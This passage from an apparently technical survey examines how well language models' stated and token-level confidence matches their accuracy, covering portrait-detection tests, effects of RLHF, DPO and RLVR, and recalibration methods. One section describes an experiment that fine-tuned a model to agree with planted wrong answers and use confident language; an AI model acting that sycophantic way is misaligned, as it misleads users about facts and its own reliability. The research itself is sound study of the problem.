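Two of the same models were close to calibrated on a visual task. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 models 198 portraits, one at a time. A third were photographs, and the rest came from two image generators. The models said whether each portrait was real and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers tested 14 models in June 2026 and five newer ones in July.

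Balanced accuracy here gives real and generated images equal weight. Most of the June models had an average confidence above their balanced accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest gap, 29 points, with a confidence of 87.5 and a balanced accuracy of 58.3%. But GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were underconfident by 3 to 7 points. Among the July models, the gap (confidence minus balanced accuracy) was +0.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, −5.7 for Claude Fable 5, −5.1 for GPT-5.6 Terra, −0.8 for Kimi K3 and +3.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

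The paper's title ends with the claim that models haven't overtaken people's calibration. "Calibration" there means whether an observer leans towards answering "real" or "AI", so the claim doesn't contradict these numbers. The paper also uses "resolution" differently from Murphy, to mean the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers. That difference was at most 7.8 points for the June models and reached 12.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

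The near-zero gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence and its accuracy depends partly on how the images are weighted. Its counts imply that it judged 180 of the 198 images correctly, or 90.9%, while its balanced accuracy was 92.8%. If the average confidence weights every image equally, the model was overconfident by about 2 points on the images it saw. Claude Fable 5 judged 183 correctly, or 92.4%, so by the same measure it would be underconfident by about 9 points.

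The two models also had the lowest Brier scores, 0.073 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.070 for Claude Fable 5, compared with 0.098 for the best June model. Kim and colleagues present this as progress in the models' ability to judge their own answers, but most of the improvement could come from higher accuracy. Claude Fable 5 answered 183 of 198 questions correctly, which gives an outcome uncertainty of 0.070. If the Brier score covers the same answers, the model did no better than it would have by stating 92.4% confidence every time. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than the 0.083 it would have scored by always stating its own accuracy rate.

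Good calibration here wouldn't necessarily carry over to real use either. Claude Fable 5 detected every generated portrait but also called 23% of the real ones AI-generated. In the test, 90% of its "AI" verdicts were right, because two thirds of the images were generated. If only 100 of 1,000 images on a website were generated, then at the same error rates the model would flag those 100 and about 205 real photographs, and only a third of its "AI" verdicts would be right. If its confidence stayed in the eighties, as in the test, it would be overconfident by about 50 points on the images it flagged.

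### Where "models are overconfident" holds

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 took both tests. Sánchez also gave them a short quiz on reading charts, so we can follow both models from easy questions to hard ones. The confidence figures for portraits come from adding the reported gap to balanced accuracy.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol: confidence | Accuracy | Claude Fable 5: confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
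| Reading charts | 97.9 | 97.1% | 89.3 | 97.1% |
| Detecting AI portraits | 92.9 | 92.8% | 82.9 | 88.6% |
| Relevant documents only | 98.5 | 82.9% | 91.8 | 89.4% |
| Relevant documents hidden among others | 97.7 | 78.9% | 88.2 | 80.5% |

From the charts to the hidden documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 18 points and its confidence by 0.2 points. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell by 17 points and its confidence by 1 point. Both models were less confident about portraits, so their confidence does vary, but it doesn't follow their accuracy. Claude Fable 5's confidence is lower, which makes it underconfident on the easier tasks and only moderately overconfident on the hardest. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence is so high that its accuracy can barely exceed it. It is calibrated when it gets nearly everything right, and its overconfidence grows by almost one point for each point of accuracy it loses.

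The claim that models are overconfident is therefore reliable for tasks they often fail, such as obscure facts, open conjectures and long searches through documents. It holds most strongly for older and smaller models. It is wrong for many easy tasks, including film titles and simple charts, and for Claude Opus 4.6 on the mixed questions of *Confidence Bench*. Newer versions have often done better, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, among Google's newest, was the worst of the 15 models on that benchmark. The most recent tests of leading models cited here date from September 2026.

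How overconfident a model appears depends on the choice of questions. Researchers favor benchmarks that are hard for current models, and some, such as SimpleQA, contain questions designed to trip models up. On such questions, a model whose confidence responds weakly to difficulty will nearly always be overconfident. Users' requests may be much easier. An operator who needs to know whether a model is overconfident or underconfident should grade a hundred or so answers from the intended task, then compare the easier half with the harder half.

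## How post-training changes calibration

Most of the overconfident models in the last section had gone through post-training. Recalibration can reverse the harm if post-training only changed the scale of their confidence, but not if it also removed the differences in confidence between right and wrong answers, because rescaling can't restore them.

The direct test would be to use the same labelled questions to recalibrate the model's confidence before and after training, then compare the Brier scores after recalibration. None of the studies below reports that comparison, so AUROC before and after training has to serve as a proxy.

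### Early evidence from RLHF models

Kadavath and colleagues mainly studied base models, but they also tested some that they had trained with RLHF. These looked badly calibrated at first, but adjusting the *temperature* made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. For a question with two options, a temperature of $T$ divides the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $T$. A temperature of 2.5, for example, turns 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.90 into 0.71. This keeps the probabilities in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, though the order can shift slightly with more than two options. If adjusting one number can correct most of the miscalibration, RLHF probably changed the scale of the models' confidence more than the ranking.

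OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made the effect widely known with two reliability diagrams for MMLU questions. The pretrained model's points are close to the diagonal, and the post-trained model's are much further away. A reliability diagram doesn't measure how well confidence ranks answers, so the diagrams are compatible with either kind of harm.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the verbalized confidence of RLHF models such as ChatGPT was often better calibrated than their token probabilities.

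### Why base models are often calibrated

Base models learn to predict tokens, so it isn't obvious why they should be calibrated about the meaning of a whole answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation. It measures confidence by sampling answers at temperature 1 and taking the share that have the most common meaning.

Suppose the most common meaning has a 70% share of the samples on many questions, but is right on only 60% of them. If there are just two possible meanings, reducing the share to 60% would improve the log score by

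$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023$$

per question. Base training minimizes the log score, so it shouldn't leave such an easy improvement unused.

The improvement is easy only if the model can make it from the first token. To give fewer answers that mean "Paris", a model has to lower the probability of starting with "Paris", "It's" or "The capital". It must therefore be able to predict, before writing anything, how often its answer will mean Paris, but it doesn't need to predict whether Paris is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement is left. They assume that training makes all the easy improvements, which has only partial theoretical support.

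The theory predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, but not for post-trained models. Nor does it predict calibration for base models that reason step by step, since they can't predict their conclusion before they start reasoning. The researchers tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. Only base models answering in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Comparing a base model that answers directly with a post-trained model that reasons first therefore mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of reasoning.

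### How a reward shifts the log-odds

RLHF usually rewards the model for good responses and penalizes it for moving too far from the starting model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of response $y$, $r(y)$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where KL is the relative entropy. Now define

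$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $\ln\pi_0(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible distribution. For any two answers $a$ and $b$,

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\ln\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}.$$

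Training therefore shifts the log-odds between two answers by the difference in their rewards divided by $\beta$. Suppose the starting model assigns probability 0.70 to answer $a$ and 0.30 to answer $b$. If the reward for $a$ is 0.2 higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the log-odds of $a$ increase by 2. Its odds rise from 2.33 to 2.33 × e² = 17.2, and its probability rises to 0.945.

A temperature change multiplies log-odds, whereas this formula adds to them. The two give the same result on every question only if the difference in reward is proportional to the starting log-odds, as it would be if the reward model gave higher rewards to answers that were already more probable under the starting model. The next table shows the results when the shift is always 2 and the evaluator chooses the temperature that restores 0.70.

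| Starting probability | After a shift of 2 | After a temperature of 3.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.760 | 0.585 |
| 0.50 | 0.881 | 0.645 |
| 0.70 | 0.945 | 0.700 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.777 |

The temperature corrects only one row, but the values are still in their original order, so subtracting 2 from the log-odds, or fitting an isotonic regression with enough data, would recover every starting value. The failure of temperature scaling therefore doesn't prove that training destroyed information.

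Confidence loses information when the log-odds shift varies between questions and can't be recovered from the final confidence. For example, an answer that starts at 0.70 and shifts by 2 ends at 0.945, as does one that starts at 0.90 and shifts by 0.65. If the starting values were the true chances, the best recalibrated value for an equal mix of the two is 0.80, with a grouping loss of 0.01.

The formula describes the best distribution for each prompt separately. Real training stops before reaching that distribution and uses one network for all prompts, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

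### Rewards for confident wording

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models used for RLHF gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, regardless of how good the responses were.

This bias could make verbalized confidence less informative. As an invented example, suppose a model writes either "95%" or "70%", and assigns "95%" a probability of 0.6 on easy questions and 0.2 on hard ones. A bonus for confident wording that shifts the log-odds by 2 raises these probabilities to 0.92 and 0.65. If the model always writes the more likely number, its answer on hard questions changes from 70% to 95%, the same as on easy ones. The probabilities still differ between easy and hard questions, so weighting each number by its probability, as Merdjanovska and colleagues do, would still give easy questions higher confidence.

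A direct attempt to induce overconfidence had little measurable effect on token-level confidence. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward. The reward was 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it, and up to 0.5 more for confident language. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38).

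That isn't strong evidence of safety. The interval for the second figure runs from 0.082 to 0.135, and training lasted only 750 steps. And because the test measured the probabilities of the option letters, it could have missed a change in how confidently the model writes.

### Confident errors in five pairs of models

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger changes. It compares five base models with their post-trained "instruct" versions on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Confidence was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Each cell below gives the base model's result first.

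| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Right, above 0.95 | Wrong, above 0.95 | Share wrong above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 2,378 → 4,133 | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 1,885 → 5,140 | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 1,406 → 4,996 | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 1,690 → 4,766 | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
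| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 2,727 → 6,727 | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

After post-training, errors with confidence of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times as common. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed 493, so grading mistakes don't explain the increase. The instruct models are overconfident, since 11% to 26% of their answers with confidence above 0.95 are wrong.

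However, correct answers above 0.95 also became 1.7 to 3.6 times as common, as they would if training had stretched the confidence scale. The instruct version of LLaMA-3.1-8B has 4,148 more answers above the threshold than the base model, including 558 more errors. If the extra answers were the base model's next most confident ones, about 13% of those would be wrong. That error rate is quite plausible for a calibrated model's answers with confidences between about 0.8 and 0.95, so a 16-fold increase in confident errors needn't mean that the model got worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Rescaling is a less convincing explanation for Mistral-7B, where 42% of the extra answers are wrong.

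The counts also give a rough AUROC. If we reduce confidence to two values, above or below 0.95, AUROC is

$$\tfrac12\,(1+\text{share of right answers above}-\text{share of wrong answers above}).$$

For the instruct version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, 49% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones are above the threshold, which gives 0.72. The five instruct models range from 0.67 to 0.77, so their token-level confidence still separates right from wrong answers fairly well, even with most of its detail removed.

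Huang and colleagues reach a bleaker conclusion from *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely sampled answers are spread over different meanings. Its AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for instruct models. They don't specify which answers these figures cover, but a related test of sampling agreement used only answers with confidence above 0.95 and found similar values, 0.535 and 0.516, so the 0.51 may have the same restriction. If so, it wouldn't carry over to all answers, because models tend to repeat their confident answers, which leaves agreement little room to vary. When the researchers resampled at temperature 0.7, 68% of the confident errors came back unchanged.

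For Qwen3-8B, the related test also gives an AUROC of 0.516 and a perfect score on another ranking measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, but these results can't both be right. In the same group of answers, token-level confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral-7B and 0.72 for Qwen3-8B, so it retained some information even among the most confident answers.

The accuracy figures raise another doubt. Accuracy falls by 8 to 11 points in every pair, which would increase ECE by up to that much even if confidence stayed the same. But in an appendix, accuracy rises after post-training, from about 39% for the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B to 51% for the instruct version when its two datasets are combined. Both sets of figures show large increases in ECE and confident errors, so the increases are probably real, but the exact multiples are uncertain.

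### How much the prompt contributes

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the chat format causes the confident errors. This table gives the number of errors with confidence above 0.95 for three pairs.

| Model | Base, with examples | Instruct, chat format | Instruct, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

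They attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights. Yet replacing the chat prompt with a bare question removed 49% of the increase for Mistral-7B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chat format either. The base models' prompt contained two worked examples and an instruction to give only a name, and the bare question had neither. Kim and Kang found that telling a model to answer briefly greatly changes its token-level confidence. A cleaner test would give the instruct models the same prompt as the base models.

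### From SFT to DPO to RLVR

Comparing base and instruct models doesn't show which stage of training is responsible, so Huang and colleagues used Tülu 3, whose developers started from Llama 3.1 8B and published the model from each stage. Average answer length stayed at about three tokens at every stage.

| Stage | Right, above 0.95 | Wrong, above 0.95 | Share wrong above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% of questions | 0.28% | 4% |
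| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

Each stage increased both the number of right answers and the number of wrong answers with confidence above 0.95. DPO added the most of these wrong answers, 363, compared with 195 for SFT and 231 for RLVR. The stages ran in a fixed order, so these figures don't show what RLVR would do without DPO before it.

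A second series, built on Mistral-7B, shows that answer length can distort counts of confident errors. Errors with confidence above 0.95 fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. But the SFT model answered in sentences of about 11 tokens, and ordinary variation in wording lowers their average probability. With a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

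DPO's loss is a log score, but it scores the probability that people prefer one response to another. If 73% of people prefer response A to response B, the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the model's log-probabilities for A and B. But preference datasets often contain only one judgment per pair, in which case the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Huang and colleagues prove this for a single pair and argue that it makes models too confident about facts they don't know.

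They tested this by training the instruct version of Mistral-7B with DPO for ten epochs (passes through the data). The number of errors made with confidence above 0.95 barely changed in the first epoch, from 1,615 to 1,630. Between the first and eighth epochs, it rose to 2,409 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.05, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model, raised the number of these errors after one epoch from 1,595 to 1,701. The log-odds formula predicts an increase, but a fourfold shift at the optimum would probably have had a far larger effect.

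After ten epochs of DPO, the model's activations still contained information about whether its answers were correct. The researchers trained a simple classifier on activations from 4,000 answers, all with confidence above 0.95 and half of them wrong. Near the final layer, the classifier's AUROC was 0.809 before DPO and 0.804 afterwards. Some of the information about correctness that seems lost from the output may therefore be recoverable from the activations.

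### Training one model in three ways

In the Tülu 3 series, the training stages differ in both data and method. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO or DPO, using the same examples from seven benchmarks for each method. When the model had to classify a text or choose an option, they measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its choice. For mathematics and trivia, they used a version of P(True), the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

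| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE relative to the starting model, and GRPO left AUROC unchanged, although the paper's abstract describes both methods as degrading confidence. Higher accuracy explains much of the improvement in ECE. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment measures only the effect of further training.

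DPO's lower AUROC comes almost entirely from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six benchmarks was 0.81 before and after DPO.

SFT did so well partly because its data included the right judgment, "Yes" or "No", for correct and incorrect answers. This trains the model directly on the log score of its own correctness. GRPO used the same judgments but gave 1 point for a correct one and 0 otherwise, which isn't a proper score. The expected reward is highest when the model always says "Yes" to answers that are more likely right than wrong and always says "No" to the rest, so training pushes confidence towards 0 or 1.

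The trivia results closely match that prediction. Xie and colleagues sorted answers into ten equal groups by confidence. After GRPO, confidence averaged 0.011 in the group with 44% accuracy and 0.959 in the next group, which had 67% accuracy. In the starting model, the jump in confidence came between the groups with 24% and 34% accuracy.

Extreme confidence values can still rank answers by their likelihood of being correct. In the top four groups after GRPO, confidence rounds to 1.000, but accuracy rises from 79% to 96%. Storing log probabilities lets an evaluator recalibrate these answers, because it preserves differences in confidence that are lost when rounding to three decimal places.

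### Confidence before and after reasoning

When a model reasons at length, an evaluator could measure its confidence at many points. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics. SFT trained the model on a larger model's correct solutions. Reinforcement learning used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. In *on-policy distillation*, the model wrote its own solutions and learned from the larger model's token probabilities.

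Their confidence measure depends on how concentrated the next-token probabilities are. It isn't a probability of being correct, so we can use it to test discrimination but not calibration. The first column below shows how well confidence before reasoning predicted whether a majority vote over sampled answers would be right. The last two columns compare an ordinary majority vote with a vote among only the 10% of solutions with the highest confidence.

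| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote | Vote among top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The reinforcement-learning model's AUROC of 0.320 is far enough below 0.5 to show that its confidence ranking is largely reversed, with wrong answers tending to get higher confidence than correct ones. The paper treats this as a sign of unreliable confidence, but reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than that of any other model. AUROC was below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, so the reversal is at least consistent. An operator who knew about it could reverse the ranking and use it, but ordinary recalibration would not correct the ranking because it preserves the order.

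After reasoning, the same model's confidence was most useful for choosing among solutions to a problem. The average gain of 5.4 points is fragile, because most of it comes from an 11-point gain on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. SFT and distillation improved majority voting, but selecting by confidence made their results worse. The distilled model became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones towards the end.

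These results cover only one starting model and one subject. Still, they show that an evaluator could find better or worse discrimination after the same training, depending on when they measure it.

### RLVR and verbalized confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured token-level and verbalized confidence before and after RLVR. They trained Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, with GRPO on mathematics problems. The next table averages their results over five benchmarks. Some of the token-level averages differ slightly from those in the paper, which don't match its individual results.

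| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.263 | 0.776 → 0.749 |
| Verbalized | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

ECE improved for both token-level and verbalized confidence because accuracy rose by 11 points. Token-level confidence kept most of its ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Verbalized confidence had little of this ability to begin with and ended near chance, with a lower AUROC on all five benchmarks. Rescaling could bring its average down to the model's accuracy but couldn't restore the ranking.

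Ma and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes overconfidence worse. Average token-level confidence on AIME 2024 rose from 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. Their measure of overconfidence, which covers only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the paper's definition, this measure can't exceed ECE, but it does for token-level confidence after training. The calculation must differ from the definition, so the drop in ECE is safer evidence about the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

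The paper also argues that RLVR must lead to overconfidence because, without a penalty for narrow distributions, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. But spreading the probability over several correct responses earns the same reward, so the objective allows a collapse onto one response without requiring it. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the log-odds formula implies that equally rewarded responses keep the relative probabilities they had in that model.

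Post-training can also improve ranking. On three code benchmarks, GRPO raised AUROC from 0.634 to 0.693, from 0.659 to 0.788, and from 0.802 to 0.821. These results don't separate token-level from verbalized confidence. Later versions of RLVR add a reward for accurate confidence, which changes the training objective.

### Which changes rescaling can reverse

The effect of SFT depends on the training examples. Training on answers alone moderately increased token-level confidence in the Tülu 3 series, with no evidence of a loss that recalibration couldn't fix. Training on labelled judgments of correctness improved both calibration and ranking. None of these experiments isolates the effect of SFT on verbalized confidence.

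Preference training has the clearest link to inflated token-level confidence. Much of that inflation looks reversible, because temperature scaling worked on early RLHF models and AUROC fell only slightly in the controlled DPO experiment. Long training is riskier because it also lowered accuracy. The reward models' bias is a good reason to expect inflated verbalized confidence, but Tian and colleagues' results suggest that the written number is not always worse than the token probability.

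RLVR can make token-level confidence more extreme without much harm to how well it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, so recalibration is worth trying if the evaluator has stored the confidence values to enough decimal places. Verbalized confidence on mathematics is the best candidate for a real loss of information, but the evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model whose verbalized confidence was already weak. An operator with a different model should measure AUROC before deciding that recalibration will be enough.

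## Choosing a repair that matches the diagnosis

Recalibration is usually the easiest repair, because it needs only graded answers and works on models whose weights are private. It can correct confidence values that are too high or too low, but if the values don't separate right answers from wrong ones, the operator needs a different confidence signal or further training.

### What recalibration can and cannot change

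Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80% right. Its Brier score is 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.17, and lowering the confidence to 0.8 reduces the score to 0.16. In this example, from *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), the questions come from two families, and the model always succeeds on one and always fails on the other. Confidences based on each question's family could score 0, so the remaining 0.16 is all grouping loss.

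The same split holds for any recalibration. Let $a(c)$ be the model's accuracy at confidence $c$, and $\tau(c)$ the new confidence that replaces $c$. Then

$$\mathrm{BS}=\text{noise}+\text{grouping loss}+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tau(c)-a(c))^2\bigr],$$

where the noise is what would remain if the forecaster knew every item's true chance. Only the last term depends on $\tau$.

A strictly increasing map keeps the answers in the same order and the same groups, so it changes neither AUROC nor Murphy's discrimination term. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models that moderate content. Every general-purpose model was very overconfident, and the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A temperature of 9 turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.62. After temperature scaling, the models still made the same mistakes, and their confidence was no better at picking out items for human review.

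A map that never decreases can still change AUROC if it merges different values, because merging creates ties. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* notes that ties can have this effect, while *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) incorrectly states that AUROC stays the same under any map that never decreases. In the six-answer example of isotonic regression, merging three values turns two badly ordered pairs into ties, which raises AUROC from 7/9 to 8/9. That gain comes from fitting the outcomes and may not carry over to new questions. Merging can't raise Murphy's discrimination, because combining groups never increases the differences between them.

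### Four ways to recalibrate

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds $z$ of the stated confidence by $T$. Platt scaling replaces $z$ with $az+b$, so it can also shift all the log-odds up or down. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, and isotonic regression does the same with groups determined from the data.

| Method | What it can correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
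| Temperature scaling (one number) | Values too close to 0 and 1, or too close to 0.5 | Cannot move a single probability across 0.5 |
| Platt scaling (two numbers) | The same errors, plus a general shift | Misses errors at particular values |
| Histogram binning (one number per bin) | Any pattern, even accuracy that falls as confidence rises | Discards differences within a bin |
| Isotonic regression (a rising series of steps) | Any pattern in which accuracy never falls | Merges values and can overfit small samples |

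The shift matters for the forecasts on open conjectures, which were all 0.50 or higher even though the model solved only 10% of the problems. Temperature scaling could at best flatten every forecast to 0.5, for a Brier score of 0.250. Subtracting 2.78 from each forecast's log-odds makes the expected number of solutions match the nine the model found and lowers the Brier score to 0.087. This score uses the band averages and is slightly optimistic because the shift was chosen using the same nine successes.

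When a simple curve fits, the exact formula may matter little. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) compared temperature scaling with beta calibration, a more flexible curve, in eight tests. Each method had the lower ECE in four, and the differences were negligible. Both formulas need finite log-odds, so if a model often outputs "100%", the operator has to cap those values first or use isotonic regression.

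### A lower calibration error that ruined the classifiers

In Resin's case study of image classifiers, histogram binning did much more damage on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, than on the ten-class dataset described earlier. The table shows scores averaged over seven classifiers and multiplied by 100. Outcome uncertainty is 0.99 throughout.

| Recalibration | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Accuracy |
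|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.039 | 0.702 | 0.327 | 77.5% |
| Histogram binning | 0.003 | 0.128 | 0.865 | 48.3% |
| Histogram binning, normalised | 0.036 | 0.494 | 0.532 | 48.3% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.021 | 0.677 | 0.333 | 77.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression, normalised | 0.033 | 0.703 | 0.320 | 77.3% |

Normalising means rescaling each image's hundred probabilities so they add up to 1. Without that step, histogram binning removed over 90% of the miscalibration and over 80% of the discrimination.

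A rough calculation explains the loss. If each class makes up 1% of the images and each bin holds a fifteenth of them, even a bin containing every image of a class has a frequency of only 15%. An image that the classifier was 99% sure about gets a probability of 15%, as do many images it was unsure about. Discrimination could then be at most 0.14, close to the 0.128 that Resin measured.

Smoothed isotonic regression keeps different outputs for different inputs by drawing straight lines between the midpoints of the steps of the isotonic fit. Binning should do less harm to a language model's confidence in a single answer than to forecasts of rare events, because the share of right answers is rarely as low as 1%. An operator should still measure discrimination before and after applying any method that merges values.

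### Using more information

If discrimination is poor, *proxymate* (2026) recommends replacing the signal through retraining, new inputs or a different model. The operator can start with signals already available. In *Safety-Flag*, token-level confidence was best at ranking errors for all six models, and sampling agreement was worse than verbalized confidence. Sampling agreement did best, however, in the audit of small Qwen2.5 models described earlier, so the operator has to compare signals on the intended task.

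Recalibrating each topic separately can also improve the ranking. For example, a model might give 0.7 to every question in two equally large topics and be right on 90% of one and 50% of the other. A single map for all the questions changes nothing, since 0.7 is already the overall accuracy. Separate maps give 0.9 and 0.5, which raises discrimination from 0 to 0.04 and AUROC from 0.50 to 0.74. This improvement comes from the topic information, so the system must have each question's topic when the question arrives. For multiple-choice questions, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes that Dirichlet scaling can reorder answers because it uses the scores of all the options.

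### Rewarding honest confidence

If no available signal works, the developer can train the model to produce a better one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, start from RLVR's reward for correctness, $y$, and subtract the Brier penalty for the model's stated confidence $q$:

$$R=y-(q-y)^2.$$

They call this method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

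$$p-\bigl[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

Expected reward is highest when the confidence is $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model also increases its expected reward by choosing the answer more likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance has 0.09.

The Brier penalty alone would not have this second property. An honest forecaster would score $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is −0.24 for the 60% answer. A nonsense answer given with a confidence of 0 would score higher, at 0.

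Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions became hard to answer. The last two columns cover six other datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
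| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, token-level confidence | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR plus a trained classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The RLVR model was wrong on 37% of the questions, and its Brier score and ECE are both 0.37, so it must have given almost every answer a confidence near 1. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.63 instead would have lowered its Brier score to 0.233 without any training. That change alone could have produced about 85% of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21. The rest, about 0.02, required confidence that varied between answers.

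On HotpotQA, token-level confidence from the RLVR model had a higher AUROC than RLCR. Its main problem there was the scale of its confidence values, which recalibration could have fixed. RLCR's advantage is clearer on the other datasets, where its AUROC was 0.68, though its ECE of 0.21 is still large. On mathematics, a separate classifier ranked answers better than RLCR did (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67), but this required training and running a second model.

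Prompting had a much smaller effect than the reward. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty only reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis, and it used less than half as many tokens that way.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the balance between correctness and calibration is wrong. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a similar version of HotpotQA. $H(p)$ is the entropy defined earlier.

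| Reward | Expected reward if honest | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $p$ | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
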